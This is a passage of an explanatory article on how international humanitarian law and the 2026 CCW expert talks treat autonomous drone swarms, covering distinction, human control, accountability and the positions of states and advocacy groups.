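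Distinction is also difficult because a target's status can change after launch. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. If it returned to civilian use after launch, a drone that recognised the bus correctly would still strike a civilian object. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, whose status seldom changes.

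Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. A commander who has lost contact with a swarm cannot do so. Launching a swarm that may lose contact can still be lawful, since a missile in flight often cannot be recalled either. But a missile reaches a place someone chose within minutes, while a swarm may search for an hour. The longer a swarm can operate out of contact, the more the commander has to foresee before launch.

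Responsibility is harder to trace in a swarm. If a flock strikes a farmhouse, an engineer may have chosen the weights, an officer may have chosen the play, and an enemy may have faked the position that drew the drones there. Panama's delegate argued for human control partly because it helps to establish who is legally responsible for a violation. Verbruggen insists that people must remain fully accountable, but asks whether it is fair to put that burden on an operator who struggles to control the weapon. A partial answer is to hold commanders responsible for the decision to launch, including when they knew they could not foresee the swarm's effects. Verbruggen also mentions logging every decision for later review, although a drone that explodes on its target destroys its log unless it transmits it first.

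### A ban or existing law

States have debated these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The ICRC wants a binding agreement that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts other autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Austria calls for negotiations on a protocol and warns that different national interpretations could undermine the law.

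Russia takes the opposite view. In another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said that existing law fully applies, that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States has long doubted the value of new terms. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States called "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a new term that humanitarian law does not require, and preferred to spell out existing rules and practical ways to follow them.

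Some experts would rely on testing. Verbruggen cites the engineer Mary Cummings's proposal for "meaningful human certification", under which only systems proven to do better than people at complex, safety-critical tasks might be approved for use. This suits a weapon used in roughly the conditions in which it was tested, but is less convincing for a swarm whose enemy can choose conditions the testers left out.

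The two sides disagree less about unpredictable weapons than their slogans suggest. The ICRC itself says that the duty to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects comes from existing law, so a ban on weapons that make this impossible would largely restate a rule that Russia and the United States already accept. A treaty could add agreement on how much testing is enough, or on how long a swarm may operate out of contact. Without such agreement, each state decides for itself whether its swarm is predictable enough, and it has a military interest in deciding that it is.

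### The text of September 2026

After three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding text under the CCW. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, dates the agreement to Friday, 4 September, while Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* dates it to Saturday. A United Nations transcript of the last day records the chair proposing to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline, and the talks then ran past midnight, which probably explains the different dates.

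The December draft of the GGE on LAWS' *Rolling text* (2025) describes the weapons it covers as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This seems to include an armed swarm as a single system. On the last day, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its purpose. If officers choose a particular formation of vehicles to attack, that counts as a specific group of targets. But the system is covered if they name only a class, such as artillery, and the swarm chooses which guns to strike.

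The changes from the July draft to the adopted text show where states disagreed. The right-hand column is based on the chair's presentation and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

| Subject | Draft of July 2026 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | Requires "human judgement and control", with specific measures | Requires "control and human judgment", with a description of how people exercise them |
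| Weapons that cannot comply with the law | Bars use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law |
| Predictability | Requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Drops all four terms, but requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects in different circumstances |

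Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. It also reports that the text lost its references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. The loss of the word "predictability" matters less than it first appears to, because understanding a swarm's anticipated effects requires some ability to predict them. But the draft had also called for adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions, which was a more specific standard for testers to apply.

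The reversed word order was deliberate. Israel's delegate had objected that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, could suggest continuous human control while the weapon operates. He wanted to allow for judgement exercised through design, mission planning and limits set in advance. Türkiye accepted the final text on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Singapore had objected to an Irish proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout an operation, saying that in air defence threats arrive within seconds and a person may have no time to intervene.

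Under this reading, a commander could satisfy the text mainly by setting a swarm's task and limits before launch. The ICRC also accepts that direct control of the weapon is not always necessary, but it regards the draft's measures as a minimum for every autonomous weapon. Canada said the measures were not cumulative obligations and should depend on the context. The ICRC noted that the draft set no maximum area or operating time, the limits that would determine how much harm a jammed swarm could do.

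In November, the CCW's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach (*UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block any new protocol.
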